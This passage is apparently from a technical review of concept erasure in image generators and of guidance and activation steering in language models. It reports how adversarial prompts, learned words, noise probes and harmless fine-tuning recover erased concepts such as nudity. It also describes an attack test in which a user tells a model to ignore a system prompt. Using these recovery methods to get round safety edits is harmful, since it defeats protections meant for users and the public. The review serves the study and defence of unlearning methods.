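An erasure method can pass one probe and fail another. RECE resists altered prompts almost as well as gradient ascent does, but a learned word or an unfinished image brings the concept back about half the time. STEREO resists both altered prompts and learned words, yet the concept appears in 21.2 percent of images that the edited model completes after 10 steps. Gradient ascent does much better on this last test, and general loss of ability cannot explain the difference, because it and STEREO leave almost the same accuracy on unrelated concepts.

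The methods rank differently again on inpainting, where the edited model fills in the masked center of a picture of the concept. The task vector method resisted learned words well but still filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. CLIP scores for the filled region alone averaged 29.5 for the unedited model, 25.9 after the task vector edit, 24.8 after gradient ascent and 22.7 after STEREO.

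Averages also hide differences between concepts. In some examples with "church", the noise-based probe recovered the object from models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO after both text searches failed. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ESD, because Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps, while its developers used 1,000.

Lu and colleagues also looked at what each model draws in place of the erased concept, making 25 images per concept at increasing strengths of the edit. Gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one consistent substitute, while the two versions of ESD gave more varied images. The researchers suggest that after a destructive edit, the prompt still guides the model toward the concept, so the model produces the nearest thing it can draw. ESD instead makes the prompt behave more like an empty one. They acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent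 substitute, so this test only supports the others.

### When the probe carries the concept

Lu and colleagues treat recovery of an erased concept as a sign that the model retains knowledge of it, but some probes may supply part of the concept themselves. Textual Inversion may do this, and so may giving the model an unfinished image to complete. That image comes from a model that can generate the concept, and after 10 steps it may already contain a rough outline.

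The results partly fit this worry. When the unedited model ran 10 steps instead of 5, recovery rose from 42.7 to 62.1 percent after UCE and from 3.2 to 21.2 percent after STEREO, as expected if the unfinished image contributed part of the concept. The edited model must contribute something too, because unfinished images led to the concept only 3.2 percent of the time after gradient ascent. How much each contributes is unknown, since nobody gave the same images to a model trained without the concept.

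Extra noise contains no picture of the concept, so the noise-based probe is more informative in principle. Its weakness is that it uses the best of 24 images. If a concept appeared in 1.3 percent of independent images, it would appear at least once among 24 about 27 percent of the time, roughly the rate found for ESD-u. The paper's proof sketch shows that noise can lead the sampler to traces of a concept, but it assumes rather than proves that those traces exist.

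A simpler comparison in the paper's appendix may be better evidence. When Lu and colleagues switched from the deterministic DDIM sampler to ordinary DDPM, the concept appeared in 13.0 percent of images after ESD-u, 20.4 percent after ESD-x and 16.9 percent after UCE. If these percentages count single images and not the best of several, ordinary prompts and an ordinary sampler were enough to bring back concepts that had seemed almost completely erased.

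*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) describes a related problem, in which a prompt that looks safe in one test produces the erased concept when generation starts from different random noise. The paper also cites earlier work that computed starting noise from which an edited model recovers an erased concept. That noise was about as likely as ordinary noise, but it could still encode information about the picture it was computed from. Randomly drawn noise contains no such information, so recovery from it is harder to explain unless the model still has knowledge of the concept.

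Later researchers have used the noise-based probe to test new erasure methods. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) erases a concept in many contexts instead of through a single fixed phrase. Under the noise-based probe, its method had a recovery score of 14.9 percent, down from 39.6 percent for the method it builds on. The paper suggests that the change makes the erasure more destructive. The lower score is consistent with that explanation, but evidence from other probes is also needed.

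### Erasing more than one word

Altered prompts work partly because many words can lead to the same concept. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared Stable Diffusion's noise predictions for "nudity", "naked", "sexual", "erotic" and "impure". The predictions for "nudity" and "naked" were close together, while the other three were farther away. Erasing "nudity" with ESD changed the predictions for "nudity" and "naked" considerably but those for the other words only a little, so a different prompt could still reach much of the concept.

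AEGIS searches for an artificial prompt near the center of this group of meanings. It then uses ESD's target to train the model away from its prediction for that prompt, and also trains against adversarial prompts that it finds along the way. To protect other concepts, it limits how far the weights move from their original values by canceling part of any erasure step that would carry them farther away. This needs no list of concepts or images to preserve.

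The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three methods for finding adversarial prompts: P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, in that order. All results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Nudity | Van Gogh's style | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 88, 73, 70 | 62, 36, 42 | 70, 60, 58 |
| STEREO | 46, 14, 7 | 48, 30, 24 | 42, 28, 18 |
| AEGIS | 12, 8, 4 | 36, 12, 10 | 28, 6, 8 |

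AEGIS resists these attacks better than ESD and STEREO for all three concepts and has a better FID. Much of the improvement comes from the artificial prompt. Without it, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against erased nudity 52 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. P4D still recovered Van Gogh's style from AEGIS in more than a third of attempts, and AEGIS was less effective on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the three attacks recovered nudity 36, 27 and 13 percent of the time.

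The main experiments test only prompts. This is a reason for caution, because STEREO's resistance to prompts did not protect it from unfinished images in Lu and colleagues' study. That resistance also does not establish that an edit will last when someone trains the model further.

### Harmless training that brings concepts back

People often fine-tune a released model so that it can draw a new subject or style. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can undo an erasure even when the new training images do not show the erased concept, an effect they call "concept resurgence". In one example, they erased the actress Jennifer Aniston with MACE, and the model could draw her again after they fine-tuned it on other, randomly chosen celebrities.

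This result is stronger evidence of stored knowledge than recovery through a learned word is. The fine-tuning set contained no pictures of the erased celebrities, so a model that had never learned a particular celebrity's face could not have drawn it after the same training. The argument is weaker for a general category such as "ship", which a model might partly piece together from related objects.

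Suriyakumar and colleagues tested seven erasure methods. They erased 100 celebrities at once, three kinds of object together (automobiles, ships and birds), and four kinds of unsafe content (self-harm, hate, violence and harassment). They then fine-tuned each model on other concepts from the same domain. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 models produced the erased content before and after fine-tuning. EraseDiff, like ESD, trains the weights to suppress the concept.

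| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4, 95.0 | 0, 10.0 | 19.2, 99.0 | 54.7, 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6, 96.5 | 0, 10.0 | 0, 35.5 | not tested |
| EraseDiff | 0, 69.3 | 0, 36.7 | 0.2, 99.5 | 31.7, 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2, 39.1 | 10.0, 26.7 | 4.5, 3.3 | 27.5, 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1, 0.4 | 0, 0 | 2.3, 3.0 | 64.9, 67.0 |

Harmless training almost completely reversed the erasure of objects by ESD and EraseDiff. It hardly affected erasure by UCE, although a learned word had brought concepts back more easily after UCE than after any other method Lu and colleagues tested. An edit can therefore survive later training while leaving the model fully able to draw the concept. UCE changes only what a word contributes through the cross-attention layers, and fine-tuning on other names may do little to restore that link.

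When the researchers fine-tuned a UCE-edited model through LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights, they found no resurgence of the erased concepts. Training all the weights, or only the cross-attention layers, caused a little resurgence. The number of erased concepts mattered only for ESD, which became much less stable as that number grew. After MACE erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough to bring some of them back.

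Sometimes the erased concept appeared when the prompt named something else. For example, a model fine-tuned to erase automobiles but preserve airplanes might draw an automobile when prompted for an airplane. ESD, UCE, MACE and SDD all showed this effect in at least one object test, so checking only prompts that name the erased concept can miss it.

To explain resurgence, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyzed a simplified model whose noise prediction is a matrix W times the noisy image. The erased concept occupies certain directions in image space, and erasure has set W to zero there. If the gradients from the fine-tuning images overlap with those directions, training changes W there again. According to their result, the part of the gradient in the concept's directions has a size of at least

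2 · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · √γ

where γ measures the overlap and ᾱ_t is the noise schedule's value from the first section. In a made-up example with two dimensions, the concept lies along (1, 0) and the fine-tuning gradients along (0.6, 0.8). The overlap γ is 0.6² = 0.36, and at ᾱ_t = 0.19 the bound is 2 · 0.9 · 0.6 = 1.08. A second bound shows that a given gradient can change the weights more when the fine-tuning images vary little in the concept's directions.

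These bounds guarantee resurgence only if every direction that the fine-tuning gradients cover overlaps with the concept, because γ is the smallest overlap across those directions and a single one with no overlap makes it zero. Suriyakumar and colleagues' conclusion that any overlap makes some resurgence inevitable therefore does not follow. The analysis also assumes that erasure left no trace of the concept in W. A model that never learned the concept would satisfy the same assumption, so the result can't explain why an erased model would recover a concept more easily than a new model learns it.

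### Edits designed to survive fine-tuning

By late 2026, resurgence was a familiar problem. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) summarizes recent work as showing that erased concepts are often suppressed instead of removed, and come back with harmless fine-tuning or a different sampling method. In *Erased but Recoverable* (November 2026), Li and colleagues tested this with even less relevant training data. They erased guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then taught the edited model to draw one particular dog from four pictures.

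The experiments used three common fine-tuning methods. DreamBooth ties a new subject to a rare word, LoRA trains a small add-on to the weights, and Custom Diffusion changes only selected parts of the model. The table gives the percentage of gun prompts that produced a gun. Co-Erasing uses both images and text to define what it erases.

| Method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
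|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Training on four dog pictures with DreamBooth raised the rate at which the ESD-edited model drew guns from 2 to 24 percent. Those pictures can't have taught the model to draw guns, so the ability must have survived the edit. The size of the effect is less certain. The rates are all multiples of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 prompts, so some of the smaller differences in the table may reflect only one or two images.

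Adversarial prompts gave mixed results for the same model. After DreamBooth, the success rate of UnlearnDiffAtk rose from 20 to 51 percent, but that of P4D fell from 47 to 24 percent. Fine-tuning may therefore make some attacks more effective and others less so. Results also depended on the concept. UCE was fairly stable for guns, but after the same fine-tuning on dogs, the rate for nudity rose from 28 to 54 percent, while the rate for Van Gogh's style stayed at 2 percent.

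Li and colleagues trace the problem to attention heads, the units that each compute part of an attention layer's output. The behavior of some heads barely changes when users fine-tune a model. If an erasure method changes these heads, later fine-tuning tends to move them back toward their original behavior, which could restore the concept. Their method, SHACE, leaves the most stable heads unchanged and edits the model elsewhere.

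To find those heads, the researchers first fine-tuned the original model on five unrelated subjects, such as a dog, a backpack and a flower. At intervals they recorded each head's output and found the eight directions in which it varied most. They compared these with the original eight directions using

similarity = ‖U_0ᵀ U‖² / 8

where the columns of U_0 and U are the original and current directions. The similarity is 1 if both sets span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. If six directions stayed the same and two moved somewhere entirely new, it would be 0.75. A head also had to keep producing output of about the same size. SHACE keeps the 30 best heads fixed and trains the other weights toward a target like ESD's, using both text and generated pictures of the concept.

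SHACE kept the gun rate at or below 6 percent after all three kinds of fine-tuning, and at 8 percent when DreamBooth training ran three times as long. The rate was 4 percent with two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose the heads, and also 4 percent when the new subject was a person or a vase. The nudity rate rose from 2 to 6 percent after DreamBooth. FID and CLIP scores on ordinary captions remained similar to those of other methods, so SHACE did not achieve these results by damaging the whole model.

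But an experiment with different choices of heads casts doubt on the explanation. Each cell gives the percentage for guns before and after DreamBooth.

| Heads left unchanged | Ordinary prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 34 | 4, 44 |
| 30 most stable (SHACE) | 0, 6 | 10, 16 |
| 30 at random | 2, 4 | 34, 42 |
| 30 least stable | 0, 4 | 28, 38 |

Under ordinary prompts, freezing random heads, or even the least stable ones, protected the edit about as well as freezing the most stable ones. SHACE does much better against UnlearnDiffAtk, but it had most of that advantage before fine-tuning. Freezing some heads clearly helps in this test, but the evidence that they need to be the stable ones is weak.

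ResAlign prepares for fine-tuning during the erasure itself. It models fine-tuning as a search for nearby weights that fit new data, then adjusts the edit so that the concept stays suppressed at those weights too. It repeats this for several kinds of fine-tuning. In Li and colleagues' tests, the rate for nudity rose from 12 to 14 percent after DreamBooth, a smaller increase than with SHACE, though from a higher starting point. Li and colleagues suggest that ResAlign may adapt less well to kinds of fine-tuning it has not prepared for. After fine-tuning with two such methods, its rate for guns rose from 4 percent to 14 and 12 percent.

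Neither method can stop someone from deliberately retraining a model on the erased concept. Li and colleagues acknowledge that SHACE and other weight-editing methods offer no general guarantee against this. Even complete removal would not be enough, because a model that never learned a concept can still learn it from pictures.

### Training on the erased concept

In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) tested two kinds of brief, deliberate retraining on models edited with ESD and UCE. One was DreamBooth with a few pictures of the erased concept. The other reversed ESD's objective, training the model toward predictions that strengthen the concept. They then ran a classifier on images of ten kinds of object, and the table shows its average accuracy.

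| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

For one object, each of the two kinds of training took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that ESD and UCE leave the ability to draw a concept largely intact.

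The fast return suggests that the concept survived erasure, but both kinds of training also supply the concept. DreamBooth trains on pictures of it. Reversed ESD trains on stronger predictions of it, which in the paper's equations appear to come from the original, unedited model. If so, the edited model was learning from a model in which the concept was intact. Elsewhere, the paper describes the method as using signals from within the erased model, which would make full recovery much stronger evidence that the concept survived.

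Results for individual objects also varied widely. After DreamBooth, recognition of chain saws in the UCE-edited model rose from 0 to 98.5 percent, above the original model's 77.3 percent. Recognition of golf balls fell from 68.5 to 15.0 percent, even though the training was meant to restore them. For art styles, the paper reports similarity scores between images and text as high as 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the original model. CLIP similarities of this kind are usually far below 1, so scores this high are hard to interpret.

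A model can also quickly learn a style it has never learned before. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a text-to-image model called Blank Canvas Diffusion almost entirely on photographs. They removed images whose captions or content suggested art, and a manual check of 10,000 remaining images found no paintings and only 71 artistic items, such as sculptures and logos. The part of the model that reads prompts was trained only on text, so its training never paired a painter's name with a picture.

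They then trained a small add-on for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. In a study with 42 participants, the images matched the artists' styles about as well as those from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same kind of add-on, although Stable Diffusion's training data probably included many millions of artworks. In 76 percent of comparisons, participants also preferred the new model's style to that of Stable Diffusion prompted with only the artist's name.

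A model may be able to learn most of what it needs to imitate a painter from the color, texture and composition in photographs. If an edited model relearns Van Gogh's style from a few dozen paintings, that is therefore weak evidence that the edit failed to remove it. The same may not be true of objects or faces, which Ren and colleagues did not test. They also did not compare how quickly the two models learned.

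### Comparison with a model that never learned the concept

The decisive test is to train the edited model and a clean one on the same pictures. Suppose the edited model needs 100 training steps before half its images show a church. If the clean model also needs 100, the quick recovery isn't evidence of stored knowledge, but if it needs 2,000, the edited model must have retained something useful.

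The studies of resurgence and retraining in Stable Diffusion described above do not include this control.

*UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025) ran the comparison on simpler image generators, which take much less compute to retrain. Its method continues training on the data to keep, with a penalty that pushes the gradients for the kept and forgotten data toward orthogonality. An update that improves the kept images should then do little to reinforce the forgotten ones. The models had to forget a class of images, such as one handwritten digit in MNIST or faces with eyeglasses in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. The researchers then compared how fast each edited model relearned the class with how fast a model trained only on the kept data learned it.

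On MNIST, the edited model relearned the class more slowly than the clean model did, which meets the standard for removal. On CelebA it relearned faster, so Mandal and Gottwald conclude that its weights still encoded the forgotten data. The same method can therefore remove one class but only suppress another, even when both edited models have stopped producing the unwanted images.

Slower relearning does not make an edited model equivalent to a clean one. The edit may have pushed the model so far from the digit that it had to undo the damage before it could learn. A fair test would also check how quickly both models learn an unrelated new class. If the edited model is slow at that too, its resistance to relearning may be a general loss of ability. Gradient ascent's poor accuracy on unrelated concepts suggests such a loss in Stable Diffusion.

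The compute needed to train a control is a serious obstacle for larger models, though perhaps not a prohibitive one. Ren and colleagues report that Blank Canvas Diffusion took 11,432 GPU-hours to train, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. Blank Canvas Diffusion could serve as an approximate control for painting styles, but it differs from Stable Diffusion in its text encoder and amount of training data, and either could change how fast it learns. A closer comparison would train a second model of the same design on the same photographs plus paintings, erase a style from it, and then teach that style to both models.

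## Subtraction and steering strength in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token's logit differs from the logarithm of its probability only by a constant, which is the same for all tokens at that step. A program can therefore add and subtract log-probabilities much as an image sampler adds and subtracts noise predictions.

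### Guidance on the next token

Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, applied CFG to text with the formula

log p_guided(z) = log p(z) + w · [log p(z | c) − log p(z)] + constant

where z is a possible next token and c is the prompt. Both predictions also take account of the text written so far. An image generator has to learn its unconditional prediction during training, but a language model can simply run without the prompt. The formula gives the same kind of tilted distribution as in image generation. Since the vocabulary is finite, this distribution exists at every w, unlike the one in the one-pixel example of a negative prompt.

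Token-by-token guidance samples exactly from the tilt for a single token, but not for a whole text. Suppose a text has two tokens and the first is A or B, each with probability 0.5, with or without the prompt. Only one token can follow A. After B comes x or y, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 with the prompt and 0.1 and 0.9 without it. At w = 2, token-by-token guidance still produces A half the time, because the prompt doesn't change the first token's probabilities. Sampling from the tilt of whole texts would produce A only 26 percent of the time, because B can lead to x, which the prompt makes five times as likely.

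Moderate guidance often helped the models of 2023. LLaMA-7B's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 73.6 to 81.3 percent at w = 1.5. But guidance lowered accuracy for every model tested on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Guidance also reduced the variety of outputs on 164 programming problems. The table shows how often the small model CodeGen-350M solved a problem with one attempt and with a hundred.

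| w | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

The gain at w = 1.1 is little more than one problem, while success within 100 attempts falls with each increase in w. Sanchez and colleagues found many problems that the model occasionally solved without guidance but never solved with it. In a separate test on Falcon-7B, guidance reduced the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 5.4 to 4.7. If these figures are in nats, that is equivalent to going from about 220 equally likely tokens to about 110.

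The negative-prompt form replaces log p(z) with the log-probability under an unwanted prompt. In a chatbot test, the negative prompt was the default instruction and the positive prompt was an edited version, such as one asking for a sad response. At w = 3, people judged the guided answer better at following the edited instruction in 75 percent of comparisons. The answers' relevance to the user's question did not decline until w reached 4.

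Later training may have made guidance less useful. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) used guidance to make models follow a developer's instructions more closely, by subtracting the prediction made without those instructions. This improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on most of their benchmarks, but helped little or not at all after they had trained the model with DPO. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that CFG has not been widely adopted for language models in general use.

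### Subtracting one model from another

Two years before Sanchez and colleagues, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, had steered text by combining the logits of three models:

guided logits = base + α · (expert − anti-expert)

To reduce toxic language, they fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on harmless online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert). They then steered GPT-2 Large with α = 2, generating 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table shows how often a prompt produced at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity is lower when a larger model assigns the text a higher probability, so lower values suggest more fluent text. The last column shows the share of three-word sequences that are distinct, a measure of variety.

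| Method | Toxic at least once | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Expert alone | 46% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Base and anti-expert | 19% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| Base, expert and anti-expert | 13% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

When the base model serves as its own expert, the formula is the same as for a negative prompt with w = 3. This version reduced toxicity considerably but lost the most fluency and variety. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to a poorer contrast between the two models. The expert and anti-expert have both learned the style of online comments, so most of that style cancels out in their difference. Without the expert, subtracting the anti-expert also pushes the text away from that style.

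### How subtraction can promote an unlikely token

A difference of log-probabilities depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, even when both are tiny. Suppose a model can continue "The weather is" with "sunny", "rainy" or a fragment of code. The table shows its predictions without and then with a prompt about a holiday in Spain, followed by the guided probabilities. The last column shows the effect of a cutoff explained below.

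| Token | No prompt | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 3, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sunny" | 30% | 60% | 79% | 19% | 95% |
| "rainy" | 69.999% | 39.9% | 15% | 1% | 5% |
| Code fragment | 0.001% | 0.1% | 7% | 80% | 0% |

The fragment makes no sense with or without the prompt, but it is 100 times as probable with it. Guidance multiplies each token's conditional probability by this ratio raised to the power w − 1. At w = 3, the fragment gets a weight of 0.001 · 100² = 10 and "sunny" gets 0.6 · 2² = 2.4. Training does little to make such ratios accurate, because tokens this rare contribute almost nothing to the loss. Image guidance has a similar weakness when it pushes samples into regions with few training images.

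This also happens in real models. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that searches for text whose log-probability under a large model most exceeds its log-probability under a small one. In one passage, the correct next token was "1961", but the difference was largest for "NetMessage", which had a probability of 3 · 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 · 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one.

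Their remedy is a plausibility cutoff that keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice. In the weather example the threshold is 6 percent, which excludes the code fragment. The cutoff also prevents the method from rejecting an obviously correct token. After the first part of "unicorn", both models are almost certain of the second part, so the difference is near zero and wrong continuations can score higher. The cutoff leaves only the correct token. DExperts similarly discards the base model's unlikely tokens before combining the logits.

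With the cutoff, human raters preferred contrastive decoding to ordinary sampling for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse, but its text was less varied. On stories with GPT-2 XL, its diversity score was 0.83, compared with 0.94 for ordinary sampling. Contrastive decoding subtracts a weaker model of the same family, as autoguidance later did, and the choice of weak model matters here too. Li and colleagues report that a simple model based on word counts worked poorly because its errors were too different from the large model's.

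### Steering vectors

Steering can also act inside the network, where each layer represents a token by a long list of numbers, its activation h. To make a steering vector by difference of means, a developer runs the model on texts that show a behavior and texts that do not, then subtracts the average activation of the second set from that of the first. During generation, a program adds α times this vector v to the activations at the chosen layer:

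h_new = h + α · v

A negative α steers away from the behavior. Im and Li (2025) proved in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that the difference of means is the single shift that brings negative activations closest to their positive counterparts in average squared distance. Another method uses the direction in which the differences between pairs vary most. If two pairs differ by (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean difference is (2, 0), but the differences vary only along (0, 1), a direction that does not separate positive from negative examples.

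In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the difference of means was the most accurate method for all seven behaviors. For corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, 90 percent of answers matched the target behavior, compared with 82 percent for a vector taken from a trained classifier and 68 percent for the direction of greatest variation. However, the proof concerns distances between activations, so it does not guarantee the best text.

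### What happens as steering gets stronger

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, developed the first theory of how α affects a model's output, using a much simplified language model. It assumes that:

- Each token belongs to exactly one concept, and each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token's probability depends only on whether its concept matches the context's, and is higher when it does.
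- The model learns one free vector for each context and turns it into logits with a single matrix, with no attention or normalization layers.
- Training has reproduced the probabilities in the data perfectly.

In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor:

p_α(z | c) = p(z | c) · e^(α · M(z)) / Z

M(z) is the token's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. Steering by difference of means is therefore another tilt. With one positive and one negative context, the formula is the same as in DExperts. If the current context is also the negative one, α = 1 gives the prediction for the positive context and values above 1 extrapolate beyond it, so α corresponds to w.

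In a made-up example, the vector steers from sadness toward joy. "Ecstatic" and "glad" belong to the target concept, joy, while "busy" is equally likely in sad and joyful contexts.

| Token | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ecstatic" | 1% | 6% | 20% | 61% | 97% |
| "glad" | 9% | 28% | 45% | 34% | 3% |
| "busy" | 30% | 42% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| "sad" | 60% | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

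"Glad" fits the target concept but still loses almost all its probability at α = 4. The formula's derivative explains why. As α increases, a token's probability changes at the rate

p_α(z | c) · [M(z) − average of M]

where the average is over the steered distribution. A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average. But the average itself keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of M, and eventually overtakes almost every token. Most tokens' probabilities therefore rise, peak and fall. M is positive for target tokens and zero or negative for all others, so off-target tokens peak first, some of them at a negative α. Only the tokens with the highest M keep gaining, and in the end they hold all the probability.

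Two further theorems describe the output as a whole. The total probability of the target concept rises with α along an S-shaped curve, even while most of its individual tokens decline. The model's cross-entropy, its average error in predicting ordinary text, increases for small α by approximately

½ · α² · (average variance of M)

Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering necessarily harms overall performance. Their conclusion depends on perfect training, which leaves no errors for steering to correct. In an imperfect model, a little steering in the right direction could reduce the error, just as moderate guidance can improve FID.

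Real transformers normalize their activations, which changes what happens at extreme strengths. The team proved that as steering strength increases, the steering vector eventually outweighs everything else, so the next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt and the cross-entropy levels off.

They tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, including versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. The twelve concepts included joy, evil, sycophancy and math. Probabilities rose, peaked and fell in all the model families, and a few tokens dominated at α = 200, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy. Cross-entropy was U-shaped around α = 0 and leveled off at large strengths, as predicted.

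Two parts of the theory have weaker support. The main plots for positive steering include only tokens that are among the most likely at α = 200, so they cannot show whether off-target tokens generally peak earlier. And the tokens that came to dominate were those with the highest M when the researchers steered the final layer, but not usually when they steered a middle layer.

Gemma 3 12B judged whether sampled texts expressed the target concept, and the S-shaped curve appeared more often than not. Sometimes the text degenerated into punctuation at intermediate strengths. In one case, the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and stricter instructions removed most of the irregularity in the curve.

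### Steering and suppression compared with prompting

Developers can also train a steering vector instead of computing it from averages. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes RePS, which trains the vector on pairs of responses, one with a concept and one without. For positive steering, training makes the response with the concept more likely than the other. For suppression, RePS removes the part of the activation that points along the vector, and training makes the response without the concept more likely. The model's own weights stay fixed.

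The team tested RePS on AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. A language model gives each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one rating is low. For suppression, answers that express the concept less get a higher rating. In the attack test, the system prompt forbids the concept and the user tells the model to ignore that prompt.

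| Test | Method | Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a concept | Prompt | 1.08 | 1.49 | 1.55 |
| Adding a concept | RePS vector | 0.89 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| Suppressing a concept | Prompt | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.26 |
| Suppressing a concept | RePS vector | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| Suppression under attack | Prompt | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Suppression under attack | RePS vector | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

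Prompting does better than steering in ordinary use but worse under attack, especially in the larger models, which follow the attacker's instructions more readily. A steering vector is not an instruction, so the user cannot simply tell the model to disregard it. However, its success depends on the layer where it is applied. The table shows the 9B model steered at layer 20. At layer 31, the vector scored 0.52 under attack, slightly below the prompt.

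The difference of means had scored only 0.32 for adding a concept on the same 9B model at layer 20. So the shift that best matches average activations is far from the best for producing useful text.

### Side effects

Later evaluations also favor prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, using 15 measures that included fluency, knowledge, mathematics, safety and social bias. Any method that changed activations and expressed the target concept more strongly than a carefully written prompt also caused more side effects overall. Stronger steering generally increased both concept expression and side effects. With prompts in other languages, steering often still had the intended effect, but fluency and relevance declined more.

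Steering toward one behavior can alter others. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim et al., 2026) measured side effects among 67 behaviors in three models. They were common and often asymmetric, so steering behavior A could change B even if steering B did not change A. The size of a side effect depended mainly on the target behavior. The researchers could often predict the direction of a side effect from the unsteered model's activations, which would let developers check for likely problems before steering.

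The damage depends on the method as well as the strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B stayed within about 3 points of its unsteered score with one method, StMP, but lost 16 points with another, StTP, when steered toward honesty. StTP also changed neutral text that needed no correction. Fixed negative prompts have the same weakness when the unwanted concept is absent.

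*Steering at the Source* (2026) found that steering too strongly made text incoherent whether it suppressed or amplified a character trait, but amplification did so at lower strengths and more abruptly. The pattern held for six personas in two models. A standard test of instruction following did not detect the early stages of incoherence, so a good benchmark score does not guarantee coherent text.

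### Steering during training

Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are difference-of-means vectors that point toward traits such as evil or sycophancy. Developers can subtract such a vector whenever the model generates text. They can also add it during fine-tuning on data that would otherwise teach the model the trait, then leave it out after training.

If training data pushes activations 3 units toward sycophancy, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce this shift. If a steering vector supplies the 3 units during training, the weights need to change less, and the finished model should be less sycophantic once the vector is removed. Subtracting 3 units at inference instead leaves the learned tendency in the weights and shifts every activation, including those unrelated to sycophancy. Chen and colleagues reported that steering during training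 preserved general abilities better than steering at inference. Steering during training aims to prevent a new tendency from forming, so its success would not show that steering can remove an existing one.

### Whether subtraction removes anything

Negative prompts, guidance, contrastive decoding and inference-time steering leave the weights unchanged, so they cannot remove a disposition from the model. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, steering by α and then by −α restores the original probabilities exactly. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of unlearning methods for language models, warns that inference-time methods may suppress outputs while leaving the underlying representation intact.

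Unlearning methods that edit the weights could in principle go further. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a way to test whether these methods remove information without needing a clean model for comparison. They chose facts that a model could not infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and applied an unlearning method to all of them. They then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. If retraining brings back the other facts, the information must still have been in the weights, because the retraining data did not contain it.

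Their main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods:

- Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the unwanted facts with ordinary training on other text.
- RMU disrupts the model's internal activations when it processes the unwanted material.
- The third method trains the model on incorrect answers.

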